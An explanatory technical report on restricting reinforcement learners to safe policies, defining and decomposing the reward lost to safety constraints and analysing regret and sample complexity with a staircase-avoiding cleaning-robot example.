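# Restricting a reinforcement learner to safe policies: how the loss in reward is defined, bounded and measured

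## Policies, values and what counts as safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns how to act by trial and error. It takes an action, observes the result and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Engineers apply the method to board games, robots, power systems, medical treatment and the training of language models. In several of these fields, a bad action can wreck equipment or injure someone. A common precaution is to let the learner choose only among ways of behaving that somebody has judged, or better still proved, to be safe. This often reduces the reward, since the behaviour it rules out may have earned the most. Measuring the loss requires exact definitions of a way of behaving, the reward it earns and safety.

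### States, actions and episodes

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) set out the parts of an MDP in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that vacuums a house, the running example in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), illustrates each part.

A state s describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and which patches of floor are still dirty. An action a is something the robot can do in that state, such as move forward, turn or stop. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. The next state can be uncertain because, for example, the wheels may slip on a rug. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there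 (the "Markov" property), so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. The reward r(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot receives for taking action a in state s.

An episode is one complete attempt at the task. It begins in a starting state, which may be random, and runs for a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. For tasks with no natural end, theorists multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If no single reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This bound is called the "effective horizon" because it plays much the same role as H. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, a reward about 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one.

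A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a randomised policy draws an action each time with probabilities π(a | s). With a fixed horizon, the best action can also depend on how many steps are left. For example, there is no point in setting off for the far bedroom with two steps left. Bennett and colleagues therefore include the time in the state.

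The value V(π) is the total reward that π earns in one episode on average:

V(π) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ].

The average runs over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy itself. Someone who knows P and r can compute it without running a single episode, by working backwards from the end. Write Vₕ(s) for the reward still to come when the robot is in state s at step h. Then

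Vₕ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) ],

where the inner sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the reward to come after the last step is zero. Taking the best action at each step instead of the average over π gives the highest value that any policy can reach. As Chen and colleagues recall, at least one deterministic policy reaches that maximum from every state at once. This holds only while every policy is available. Take some of them away, and the best remaining policy from the kitchen may be a poor one from the hall.

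Papers scale rewards differently, which matters when comparing their results. Chen and colleagues let each step earn up to 1, so a ten-step episode can earn up to 10. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025), a doctoral thesis on learning with a given set of policies, scales rewards so that a whole episode earns at most 1. For a ten-step episode, an error of 0.1 is therefore 1% of the possible range on Chen and colleagues' scale and 10% on Li's.

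### Four routes past a staircase

In this made-up example, the robot has H = 10 steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step on which it cleans new floor, and 0 otherwise. It can follow one of four policies.

| Policy | Total reward V(π) | Probability of a crash per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0.10 |
| Corridor edge | 8 | 0.02 |
| Long way | 5 | 0 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut crosses the open landing at the top of the stairs. The corridor edge keeps closer to the wall and wastes two steps, the long way spends half its steps on floor that is already clean, and staying put cleans nothing. A crash is a fall down the stairs, and the reward includes no penalty for it. In this example, the robot falls just after cleaning the last patch, so a shortcut episode that ends in a crash still earns 10. The shortcut has the highest value of the four policies.

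One remedy is to subtract a penalty c for every crash. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 0.10c, the corridor edge 8 − 0.02c and the long way 5. The shortcut scores highest if the penalty is below 25, the corridor edge if it is between 25 and 150, and the long way only if it is above 150. Whoever sets the penalty needs these thresholds to know which behaviour it will favour, but the thresholds depend on crash probabilities that nobody has measured when training begins. This is a good practical reason to state the safety requirement separately. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason, which is that an agent with a separate safety limit cannot get a high score through harmful behaviour.

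### Why a learner gets a policy class

A policy class Π is the set of policies the learner may return. In the example, Π has four members. Designers restrict this set, often for reasons unrelated to safety.

The simplest reason to restrict the learner to a set of policies Π is that there are too many policies. A robot with 4 actions and only 20 states has 4²⁰ deterministic policies, about a trillion, even if its choice of action doesn't depend on the time step. Good algorithms do not try them one by one, but they still struggle when the state is a camera image and the robot may never see the same image twice. Li points out that methods that keep a separate entry for every state cannot scale to images, text or audio. Li also restates a "no free lunch" result: in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows with the smallest of three numbers, which are the number of policies in Π, the number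 of states times the number of actions, and the number of possible action sequences in an episode. Four actions over ten steps give about a million sequences, and there are far more possible camera images than that. Without further assumptions about the environment, the number of policies in Π is the only one of the three that a designer can easily make small.

The choice of tools can also determine the policy class. When an engineer chooses a neural network architecture, Π becomes the set of all policies that the network can represent under some setting of its weights. This set may not include the best possible policy.

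Safety is another reason to restrict the set of policies. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes safe reinforcement learning as a search for the highest value within the part of Π that meets the safety requirement. *Guardian* (2025) uses a strict version, in which an external rule marks each action in each state as permitted or forbidden, and a policy qualifies only if it gives every forbidden action zero probability. This excludes even a randomised policy that takes one forbidden action in a million tries. A safety rule can also be combined with other restrictions, as when a network architecture fixes a class of policies and the rule then removes part of it.

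Under the standard theoretical guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a learner returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best value in Π. If Π contains all four routes, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, each training run must have at least a 95 per cent chance of ending with a policy worth 9 or more, and only the shortcut qualifies. With ε = 2, the corridor edge would also qualify. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes it needs to meet the guarantee, and a smaller ε or δ raises it.

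δ is the chance that a training run ends with a policy whose reward falls short of the guaranteed level. It is easily confused with the probability of a crash, which belongs to the policy and applies every time the robot sets out. A learner can meet its PAC guarantee by returning a policy that takes a shortcut and crashes in one episode out of ten.

### Episodes, simulators and logs

How much a learner can find out, and who is harmed while it learns, depend on its access to the environment. Chen and colleagues organise their monograph around three kinds of access.

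In online learning, the learner runs episodes. In each one it picks a policy, starts where the environment puts it, and sees only the states that its own actions lead to. The robot has to drive to the landing to learn about it. The learner therefore has to choose between exploration (trying things to gain information) and exploitation (using what already seems to work).

With a generative model, or simulator, the learner can name any state and action and receive a random next state drawn from the true transition probabilities. It can query a state many times without first having to reach it. It can also simulate an online episode by making one query for each step. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) notes that online learning is therefore never easier than learning with a generative model, and that any proof that a problem is hard with a simulator also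 applies to online learning. Li counts a single transition as one simulator sample but an entire episode as one online sample, so when episodes have H = 10 steps, one online sample corresponds to ten queries.

In offline learning, the learner receives a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, perhaps from human drivers or an older controller, and cannot try actions for itself. People usually choose this approach because collecting new data is expensive or dangerous. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) mentions robotics and healthcare, where data are expensive, and driving, where experiments are risky. The main weakness is limited coverage. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), what a learner can guarantee depends largely on the quality and quantity of the data set. If no robot in the log ever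 drove along the corridor edge, the learner can hardly infer from the log alone that the route is worth 8.

### A safe result and safe training

For the cleaning robot, safety means first of all not rolling off the staircase. Bennett and colleagues also want it to keep off electrical cords and not vacuum up the owner's possessions. They treat every action in every state as either safe or unsafe. Other researchers limit an expected cost or a probability of harm; Wachi and colleagues review seven common formulations. In the small example, a rule against any chance of a crash permits only the long way and staying put, while a rule that allows one crash in fifty episodes also permits the corridor edge.

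Whatever the rule, a claim of safety can be about the policy that training returns or about what the learner does during training. Bennett and colleagues list these as separate goals, and the second requires that the agent take no unsafe action in any training episode. Neither goal implies the other. A learner that tries each of the four routes 100 times will crash about 12 times on average, ten on the shortcut and two along the corridor edge, but it may then return the long way, where it never crashes. A learner that only reads logs runs no episodes, so it causes no new crashes during training, but it may still return the shortcut.

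In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) use "safe exploration" for the problem of keeping every intermediate policy safe, as well as the final one. Whether this is necessary depends on how the policy is trained. With an accurate simulator or a massive data set, only the final policy has to be safe, since a robot that falls down simulated stairs, for example, harms nobody. But Yang and colleagues observe that accurate simulators are rare for robots and cars. A policy that moves from a simulator to a real house for further training also meets situations outside the region known to be safe again.

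Wendl and colleagues accept poor reward while the agent is learning, but require the safety limit to hold in every episode from the start. The limit applies to expected cost, and they prove that the agent stays within it with high probability, given a set of assumptions about the environment. Bennett and colleagues prove the stricter result that no unsafe action occurs, provided that their own assumptions hold. Readers need to know which guarantee a claim of "safe training" refers to, because an expected cost within budget still allows individual bad episodes.

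A learner that may not make a mistake even in its first episode needs a safe way to act before it has any data. Bennett and colleagues therefore assume a known safe policy, π_safe. For the cleaning robot, this can be "don't move" (the stay-put row of the table). In other applications, it might end the episode early or hand control to an expert. Wendl and colleagues instead start from a cautious policy learned from old data or in a simulator, and their agent falls back on it when the predicted cost gets too close to the limit.

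Yang and colleagues assume that an interaction, once begun, has to continue until the task ends, so their agent cannot avoid an unsafe state by stopping just before it. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has the same constraint, so its known safe policy has to be much more sophisticated than standing still.

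## Measuring the gap to the best policy in a class

Suppose that training ends and the cleaning robot has a policy worth 4.6. Whether that is a good result depends on what the robot could have earned instead, and therefore on which other policies count. Bennett and colleagues use suboptimality as their main measure of success. It compares the returned policy, written π̂, with the best policy in a stated class Π:

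SubOpt(π̂; Π) = sup V(π) − V(π̂), where the supremum runs over all π in Π.

The highest value among the four routes past the staircase is 10. The shortcut therefore has a suboptimality of 0, the corridor edge 2, the long way 5 and staying put 10.

The supremum is the smallest number that no value in the class exceeds. In a finite class this is the highest value, but an infinite class may have no best member. Suppose Π consists of the policies that take the corridor edge with some probability p below 1 and otherwise stay put. Each policy is worth 8p, which can be arbitrarily close to 8 but never reaches it. The supremum is therefore 8, and every policy in the class has a positive suboptimality.

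If π̂ belongs to Π, the supremum is at least V(π̂), so the gap is never negative. Bennett and colleagues require π̂ to belong to Π. Li lets the learner return any rule that maps states to actions, so the gap can be negative. For example, if Π contains only the long way and staying put, and the learner returns the corridor edge, the gap is 5 − 8 = −3. That is a good result if only reward matters, but if Π was meant to keep the robot safe, a negative gap means the learner has returned a policy outside Π, which may be unsafe.

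A policy outside a safe class can still be safe. A learner might join the first half of one policy in the class to the second half of another and get more reward than either. If the safety rule forbids particular actions and neither policy ever takes them, the combination is safe too. But it can be unsafe if the rule sets a budget for expected cost. If the first policy uses up the budget in its first half and the second policy does so in its second half, the combination can incur twice the allowed cost.

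### Four parts of the total loss

A suboptimality of 0 means little if the class holds only poor policies. To count everything that the restriction gives up, compare π̂ with the best of all policies, inside Π or not. Two smaller classes, both in Bennett and colleagues' notation, help to locate the loss. Π_safe contains the policies in Π that really meet the safety requirement. Π(D) contains those that the data D collected so far prove to be safe. Write B_all, B_Π, B_safe and B_D for the best values (strictly, the suprema) over all policies, Π, Π_safe and Π(D). Adding and subtracting the three middle values gives

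B_all − V(π̂) = (B_all − B_Π) + (B_Π − B_safe) + (B_safe − B_D) + (B_D − V(π̂)).

The four differences are the representation cost, the safety cost, the certification cost and the learning error. None can be negative if each class lies inside the one before it, because removing policies never raises the best value. For the learning error, π̂ must also come from Π(D), the class the learner searched, to rule out a negative value.

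Whether Π(D) lies inside Π_safe depends on assumptions. Bennett and colleagues assume that the true safety rule is among the candidate rules their algorithm considers. If it isn't, the data may appear to prove that the corridor edge is safe when the requirement is zero risk. B_D is then 8 while B_safe is 5, so the certification cost is −3. Their known safe policy guarantees that Π(D) is never empty.

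We can apply the split to the staircase with a requirement of zero crash risk. Π contains the four routes and every policy that picks one of them at random at the start of an episode. Picking at random does not change any of the best values, because an average cannot exceed the highest number in it. The representation cost is 0, because ten steps with a reward of at most 1 each cannot yield more than the shortcut's 10.

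| Part of the loss | Difference | Long way and staying put certified | Only staying put certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation cost | B_all − B_Π | 0 | 0 |
| Safety cost | B_Π − B_safe | 5 | 5 |
| Certification cost | B_safe − B_D | 0 | 5 |
| Learning error | B_D − V(π̂) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total loss | B_all − V(π̂) | 5.4 | 10 |

When the data are sufficient to certify both the long way and staying put as safe, the learner in this example takes the long way in 92% of episodes and stays put in the rest. Its value is 0.92 × 5 = 4.6, and its suboptimality within the class it searched is 5 − 4.6 = 0.4. When the data are sufficient to certify only staying put, the learner has no other choice, so its value and its suboptimality within the class are both 0. Suboptimality within the class alone therefore ranks the robot that never moves above the one that cleans the floor, even though the robot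 that cleans has the higher value.

Each part also has a different remedy. More training episodes can reduce the learning error, and more evidence about safety can reduce the certification cost. The safety cost of 5 will fall only if the owner accepts some risk or changes the house, for instance by fitting a stair gate that makes the shortcut safe. In a real application, nobody knows B_all or B_safe exactly, so an engineer has to bound or estimate these parts.

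### Relatives in statistical learning

This report coined the four names, but two of the parts closely resemble quantities in statistical learning, the theory of how well a rule learned from a sample performs on new cases. In that theory, the learner chooses a hypothesis, such as a classifier, from a hypothesis class. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) gives the usual split of the hypothesis's excess error, which is its error above the lowest that any rule could achieve. The approximation error is the excess error of the best hypothesis in the class. The estimation error is the difference in error between that hypothesis and the one the learner chose. Representation cost corresponds to approximation error, and learning error to estimation error.

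*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that the approximation error does not depend on the data. A larger class can only lower it, but may raise the estimation error, because the best hypothesis becomes harder to find with limited data. Like the approximation error, the reward lost by restricting the learner to safe policies does not depend on the data, because the environment and the safety requirement determine it.

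Certification cost has no counterpart in the classical split, where the class stays the same as data arrive. Here the class, Π(D), grows as evidence accumulates. The larger class lowers the certification cost but gives the learner more ways to choose badly. In the table, adding the long way to Π(D) removes a certification cost of 5 but allows a learning error of 0.4.

The closest published analogue is a step in a proof in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021). The algorithm uses a stricter cost limit than the real one to allow for errors in its estimates. The proof separates the reward lost through this stricter limit from the reward lost in an opening block of episodes and from the effects of estimation error. If the real limit is τ, the algorithm lowers it by ε, and some policy has cost c⁰ < τ, then the stricter limit reduces reward by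 at most εH/(τ − c⁰) per episode, where H is the episode length. With H = 10, τ − c⁰ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 per episode.

### Choosing the comparison

The same policy can have a small or large suboptimality depending on the class it is compared against. The policy worth 4.6 has a suboptimality of 0.4 against Π_safe and 5.4 against Π. The policy that stays put has a suboptimality of 0 against Π(D), 5 against Π_safe and 10 against Π.

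A single paper can use more than one comparison. Bennett and colleagues state their goal as a policy that is both safe and within ε of the best in Π. In the staircase example, no learner can achieve this with ε below 5, because no safe policy earns more than 5. Their theorem instead guarantees a gap of at most ε to the best policy in Π_safe, which a learner can achieve. This guarantee covers the learning error and the certification cost, but not the safety cost. They bound the certification cost by H times the chance that a safe policy reaches a state where safety is still uncertain.

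Another option is to leave the comparison open. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) studies a learner with a safety mechanism that steps in when an action looks too risky. The learner trains on a modified task that penalises it for triggering the mechanism. If the result is within ε of optimal on that task, then for any comparison policy π*,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2P(π*)/(1 − γ) + ε.

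Here P(π*) is the probability that π* triggers the mechanism, with later steps discounted by γ. For a policy that never triggers it, the bound is ε. With γ = 0.9 and P(π*) = 0.05, the bound is 1 + ε. With P(π*) = 0.5, it exceeds 10, the largest possible discounted total reward, so the bound is uninformative. A small reported gap therefore means a small gap to policies that the mechanism would rarely interrupt.

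### Regret over the whole of training

Regret includes what the learner did before it returned π̂, which final suboptimality leaves out. If the learner runs policy π_k in episode k, its regret over K episodes is the sum of B − V(π_k), where B is the best value in the comparison class. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) use Π_safe as the comparison class in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*.

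The robot that tries each of the four routes 100 times and then chooses the long way as its final policy has a final suboptimality of 0 against Π_safe. Its regret against Π is 100 × (0 + 2 + 5 + 10) = 1,700. Its regret against Π_safe is 100 × (−5 − 3 + 0 + 5) = −300, which is lower than the regret of 0 it would have if it always took the best safe route. The regret is negative because the robot took risky routes in 200 episodes, and those routes earn more reward than the best safe route.

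A learner can end with zero regret by alternating between unsafe policies that earn too much and overcautious ones that earn too little, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) had drawn attention to this problem under the name "error cancellations". At the staircase, a robot that alternates between the shortcut and staying put earns 5 per episode on average, the same as the long way. Safety violations can also cancel when summed. If the rule allowed a crash probability of 0.05, the shortcut would exceed it by 0.05 and staying put would fall below it by 0.05.

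Müller and colleagues therefore count only the positive part of each term, for both reward and safety, and call the result strong regret. On this measure, the alternating robot loses 5 in every second episode and gets no credit for the others. The difference matters in practice because primal-dual algorithms, a common family that adjusts the policy and a penalty for violations in turn, do swing between the two kinds of policy. Their average over training approaches the right answer, but the latest policy may keep oscillating. Müller and colleagues gave the first primal-dual algorithm whose strong regret provably grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode tends to zero. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) goes further and keeps the total violation nearly constant, however long training lasts.

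Zuo, Stradi and colleagues let negative terms count towards regret but report violations separately. They sum the amount by which expected cost exceeds the threshold at each step, and steps below the threshold do not offset those above it. Their regret figure should be read alongside the violation figure, because unsafe exploration can lower regret.

Theorists often convert a regret bound into a guarantee about one returned policy. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual method, which is to run the learner for T episodes and then return one of the T policies at random. If the expected average regret is at most εδ, the chance of returning a policy with a gap above ε is at most δ. For example, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, if more than 5% of the policies had a gap above 1, the average regret would exceed 0.05. This argument works only if no gap is negative. The alternating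 robot has an average regret of zero against Π_safe, but a random draw returns either the shortcut or staying put. The paper also notes that the method does not work for regret bounds that depend on how easy the particular environment is.

Some theorists instead count mistakes, meaning the steps or episodes in which the policy falls short by at least ε. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) notes that this count can rank learners differently from regret. Suppose one robot stays put for 10 episodes before it settles on the long way, while another earns 4 per episode for 30 episodes before it does the same. With ε = 1, the first robot has 10 mistakes and a regret of 50 against Π_safe, while the second has 30 mistakes and a regret of 30.

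A bound on mistakes gives only a weak bound on regret, because the learner can lose almost ε in every episode that does not count as a mistake. With about 1/ε² mistakes in T episodes, regret can reach the order of 1/ε² + εT. Setting ε to about T^(−1/3) minimizes this sum, which is then of order T^(2/3). *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) derives this limit. It also constructs a learner that satisfies a regret bound but makes infinitely many mistakes.

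Li prefers guarantees about the final policy because they allow comparisons between online learning, simulators and logs. Regret is a more natural measure for training in the real house, because each poor episode there leaves the floor dirty.

### What the learner returns and what it runs

Restricting a learner to Π can limit the policy it returns, the policies it runs during training, or both. Bennett and colleagues restrict both. The reinforcement learning algorithm inside their method may follow only policies from the class it receives, and they give it only classes they can certify as safe from the current data.

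In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, the online learner may run any policy during training, and the policy it returns is compared with the best one in Π. In importance sampling, one of the methods the paper describes, the learner picks every action uniformly at random. It then estimates the value of each policy in Π from the episodes in which the random actions matched that policy, and returns the policy with the highest estimate. With 4 actions and 10 steps, about one episode in a million matches a given deterministic policy. Even if every policy in Π is safe, the robot would move at random beside the stairs throughout training.

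Zuo and colleagues use Π_safe for comparison and allow unsafe actions while the learner finds out which policies are in that class. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, require every policy the learner runs to keep its expected cost within the limits, and give the learner a known safe policy to start from. The losses in their setting can change arbitrarily between episodes, so they compare the learner with the single safe policy that would have done best over the whole run.

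When the limit applies to expected cost, a method can execute only safe policies and still run some episodes with a risk above the limit. If a candidate policy may exceed the limit, the method that Zuo and Stradi analyse chooses at random between the candidate and the known safe policy at the start of the episode. Suppose the limit is a crash probability of 0.05, the known safe policy never crashes, and the candidate crashes with probability at most 0.10. The method then chooses each with probability one half. The combined policy meets the limit, but in half of the episodes the robot follows a route whose crash risk may be as high as 10%.

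### Agnostic learning

A policy can have low suboptimality in Π even if Π does not contain the best of all policies. In agnostic learning, the learner only has to meet the PAC guarantee for Π, and the representation cost may be above zero. Realisability is the assumption that Π contains an optimal policy, which makes the representation cost zero.

Li takes the idea from classification. Suppose that simple classifiers in some class label photographs of the floor as "stairs" or "no stairs", and that the best of them gets 8% of new photographs wrong. An agnostic learner with ε = 0.02 must return a classifier with an error of at most 10%, but it does not have to match a more complicated classifier outside the class. Classification is a special case of reinforcement learning, with a single step, two actions and a reward of 1 for the correct label.

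One reason to take this view is that realisability is hard to check. Li also notes that guarantees that rely on a correct model of the environment, or of the values in it, can fail badly when the model is only slightly wrong. Restricting a learner to safe policies adds another reason, because the restriction can exclude the best policy for reward alone. At the staircase, that policy is the shortcut, so a method that assumes Π_safe contains it has no guarantee. If the rule only forbids certain actions, though, an engineer can delete them and treat what remains as a smaller decision process. Π_safe may well contain the best policy for that process, so realisability becomes plausible again.

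Agnostic guarantees usually need other assumptions instead. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. It assumes that Π is convex, meaning that blending the action probabilities of two policies in Π gives another policy in Π. It also assumes variational gradient dominance. Roughly, this means that whenever a policy performs much worse than the best in Π, some direction within Π offers a noticeable improvement, so the algorithm does not get stuck at a poor policy.

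The analogy with classification fails because a reinforcement learner can find out less from its data. One labelled photograph is enough to check whether each classifier in the class would have been right about it. This makes it possible to identify exactly which classes a learner can handle, namely those with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. An episode shows only what followed from the actions the robot took, so a hundred trips along the corridor edge provide no evidence about the shortcut beyond the point where the two routes part.

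## How many episodes it takes to find the best policy in a fixed class

The most direct way to find the best of the four routes past the staircase is to try each one many times. On Li's scale, where an episode earns at most 1, ε = 0.1 is one patch of floor in ten. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, shows that about 1,000 runs of each route are enough to bring all four averages within 0.05 of their true values with 95 per cent probability. The route with the highest average then earns at most 0.1 less than the best route. The search takes about 4,000 episodes, and the robot crashes in about 120 of them.

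The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to |Π|, the number of policies in the class. A neural network can represent far too many policies for this to be practical. Methods that need fewer episodes use each one as evidence about many policies.

### One batch of episodes for every policy

Importance sampling does this with uniformly random actions. From n episodes, it estimates the value of each policy π as

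v̂(π) = (A^H / n) × Σᵢ mᵢ(π) Rᵢ.

A is the number of actions, Rᵢ is the total reward of episode i, and mᵢ(π) is 1 if π would have chosen every action in that episode and 0 otherwise. Random actions match a given deterministic policy in one episode out of A^H on average. Multiplying by A^H makes up for the episodes that do not match, so the estimate is unbiased.

This correction requires many episodes. For a single episode, the term A^H × mᵢ(π) × Rᵢ is usually zero and occasionally as large as A^H, so its variance can reach (A^H)² × 1/A^H = A^H. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n, so the typical error is the square root of A^H/n, which falls below ε once n is about A^H/ε².

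The number of policies also matters, because the learner returns the policy with the highest estimate, and a poor policy can have the highest estimate by luck. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, the learner can allow each estimate a δ/|Π| chance of failure. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as n grows, so this adds only a factor of log(|Π|/δ) to the number of episodes. The natural logarithm of |Π| is about 14 for a million policies and 28 for a trillion. The learner therefore needs on the order of A^H log(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes.

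With 4 actions and 10 steps, that is more than 100 million episodes, even before including the logarithm. Trying the four routes in turn takes far fewer. The shared batch needs fewer episodes than trying each policy in turn only when the class has more than about a million policies. In 1999, Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng developed this way of scoring a whole class on shared data, under the name "reusable trajectories".

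### What the worst case hides

Even with a simulator, the "no free lunch" lower bound for the worst policy classes is on the order of

min{A^H, |Π|, SA}/ε²

samples, where S is the number of states. Three known methods nearly reach the three terms. Importance sampling handles a short horizon, trying each policy handles a small class, and algorithms that keep a table of states handle a small environment.

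This applies to the worst classes, and a particular class can be much easier. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* gives an example with two actions, in which each policy takes a default action in every state except one. For a robot, the default might be to follow the wall, with each policy making an exception at one spot. If the environment has enough states, the smallest of the three terms is 2^H, which is about a million at H = 20. Yet a learner needs only on the order of H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithms, because such a policy makes at most one exception per episode.

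### Spanning capacity

Spanning capacity, C(Π), measures this kind of simplicity. In a deterministic environment, every episode starts in the same state and each action has exactly one outcome. For each time step in such an environment, we can count the state-action pairs that at least one policy in Π reaches. C(Π) is the largest such count over all time steps and all deterministic environments with the given states and actions. It depends only on the class, so a designer can study it before running the robot.

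With one-exception policies, by step 20 the robot is either still on the default path or has left it at one of the 20 steps, so the largest count is 21, or H + 1 in general. If policies can choose freely between two actions in every state, and there are enough states to keep all the paths apart, the count doubles at every step. Classes that allow two or three exceptions have counts between these two.

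| States in which a policy may depart from the default | C(Π) at H = 20 |
|---|---|
| At most 1 | 21 |
| At most 2 | 211 |
| At most 3 | 1,351 |
| Any number | 1,048,576 |

A small change in a restriction's wording can matter a great deal. If the rule allows one exceptional state at each time step, instead of one in total, the policy can make an exception at every step of an episode, and the capacity rises from 21 to 1,048,576.

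C(Π) limits how fast any learner can learn. Suppose that, in the environment and at the time step with the largest count, only one of the counted pairs has a reward, and that reward is 1. Each episode passes through only one pair at that step, so a learner needs on the order of C(Π) episodes to find the reward.

Random transitions do not make the worst case any larger. At each time step, every state-action pair has a highest probability with which any policy in Π reaches it. The coverability of an environment is the sum of these probabilities at the step where that sum is largest. In a deterministic environment, each probability is 0 or 1, so the sum counts the pairs that policies in Π can reach. The highest coverability over all environments, random ones included, equals C(Π).

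A particular house may have much lower coverability than C(Π), but this does not guarantee that a learner needs fewer samples there. Li constructs environments whose coverability stays constant while the number of samples needed, even with a simulator, grows with C(Π), which is exponential in H in this construction.

### Learning with a simulator

For classes of deterministic policies, C(Π) determines how many queries a learner with a simulator needs, to within a factor of about H log|Π|. The learner needs at most on the order of H × C(Π) × log(|Π|/δ)/ε² queries and at least on the order of C(Π) × log(1/δ)/ε².

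The upper bound uses another idea from Kearns, Mansour and Ng, the trajectory tree. The learner starts from one initial state and queries the simulator for one random outcome of each action that some policy in Π would take there. It does the same at each new state. The stored outcomes form a deterministic version of the environment, in which the learner can follow every policy in Π from start to finish without further queries. At most C(Π) state-action pairs appear at each of the H steps, so the tree takes at most H × C(Π) queries to build. A policy's reward in one tree is an unbiased estimate of its value and always lies between 0 and 1, so it avoids the huge weights of importance sampling. About log(|Π|/δ)/ε² trees are enough to compare all the policies.

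For the one-exception class at H = 20, a tree takes at most 420 queries. The method only returns to states it has already seen, so the simulator does not have to jump to arbitrary states. The lower bound holds even for a simulator that can start from any state.

### What a safety restriction does to the count

If Π_safe is a subset of Π, policies in Π reach every state-action pair that policies in Π_safe reach. The largest count of reachable pairs therefore cannot be higher for Π_safe, so C(Π_safe) ≤ C(Π). The logarithm of the number of policies cannot rise either. A safety restriction fixed in advance can thus reduce the number of simulator queries, though removing a few policies from a large class may leave the capacity unchanged.

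Rules that forbid certain actions in certain states often reduce it a lot. Suppose that there are two actions and that Π contains every combination of the permitted ones. Write N_h for the number of states at step h in which both actions remain permitted, and M_h for the number of permitted state-action pairs at that step. Li shows that the largest count at step h, C_h, then follows the rule

C_h = min{M_h, 2C_(h−1), C_(h−1) + N_h}, with C₀ = 1.

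If the safety rule leaves a real choice in only three states at each step, the counts run 2, 4, 7, 10 and so on, as long as M_h is large enough not to matter. At step 20 the count is 58, compared with about a million for free choice. The restricted class still contains 2⁶⁰ policies, since there are 60 states with a choice. With δ = 0.05 and constants left out, the upper bound for this class is about 52,000/ε² queries, while the lower bound for the unrestricted class is about 3.1 million/ε². Because this compares an upper bound with a lower bound, the saving is not just a result of loose upper bounds.

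Searching only Π_safe returns a policy within ε of the best in Π_safe, so its reward can fall short of the best in the larger class Π by ε plus the gap between the best policies in the two classes. The learner must also know Π_safe at the start, or at least be able to tell which policies belong to it. A learner that comes within ε of the best policy in Π also does at least as well as the best in Π_safe, up to ε, but the policy it returns may be unsafe.

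### Why whole episodes are harder

When transitions are deterministic, a robot that runs whole episodes needs at most a constant multiple of the simulator's upper bound, because it can return to any state by repeating the actions that led there. When transitions are random, the same actions may lead elsewhere, and C(Π) alone no longer determines how many episodes the robot needs.

The proof in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* uses a collection of "combination locks", which can be pictured as houses. Each episode puts the robot in one of 2^(2H) houses at random, about a trillion if H = 20. In a small share of the houses, around ε, the robot gets a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 if it takes the right action at every step, and with probability 1/2 if it makes any mistake. In all the other houses the probability is 1/2 whatever the robot does. Correct and incorrect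 paths look alike, so the robot cannot see on a first visit that it has made a mistake, and it almost never visits the same house twice. A simulator would let it return to the same house as often as needed.

For every whole number ℓ from 2 to H, within limits on ε, there is a class of about 1/(6ε^ℓ) policies with a capacity of at most order H^(4ℓ+2). To get within ε/16 of the best policy in this class, a learner needs on average at least 1/(120ε^ℓ) or 2^(H/3−3) episodes, whichever is smaller. The first figure is one episode for every 20 policies. Apart from constants and powers of 1/ε, the learner can do little better than try the policies one at a time.

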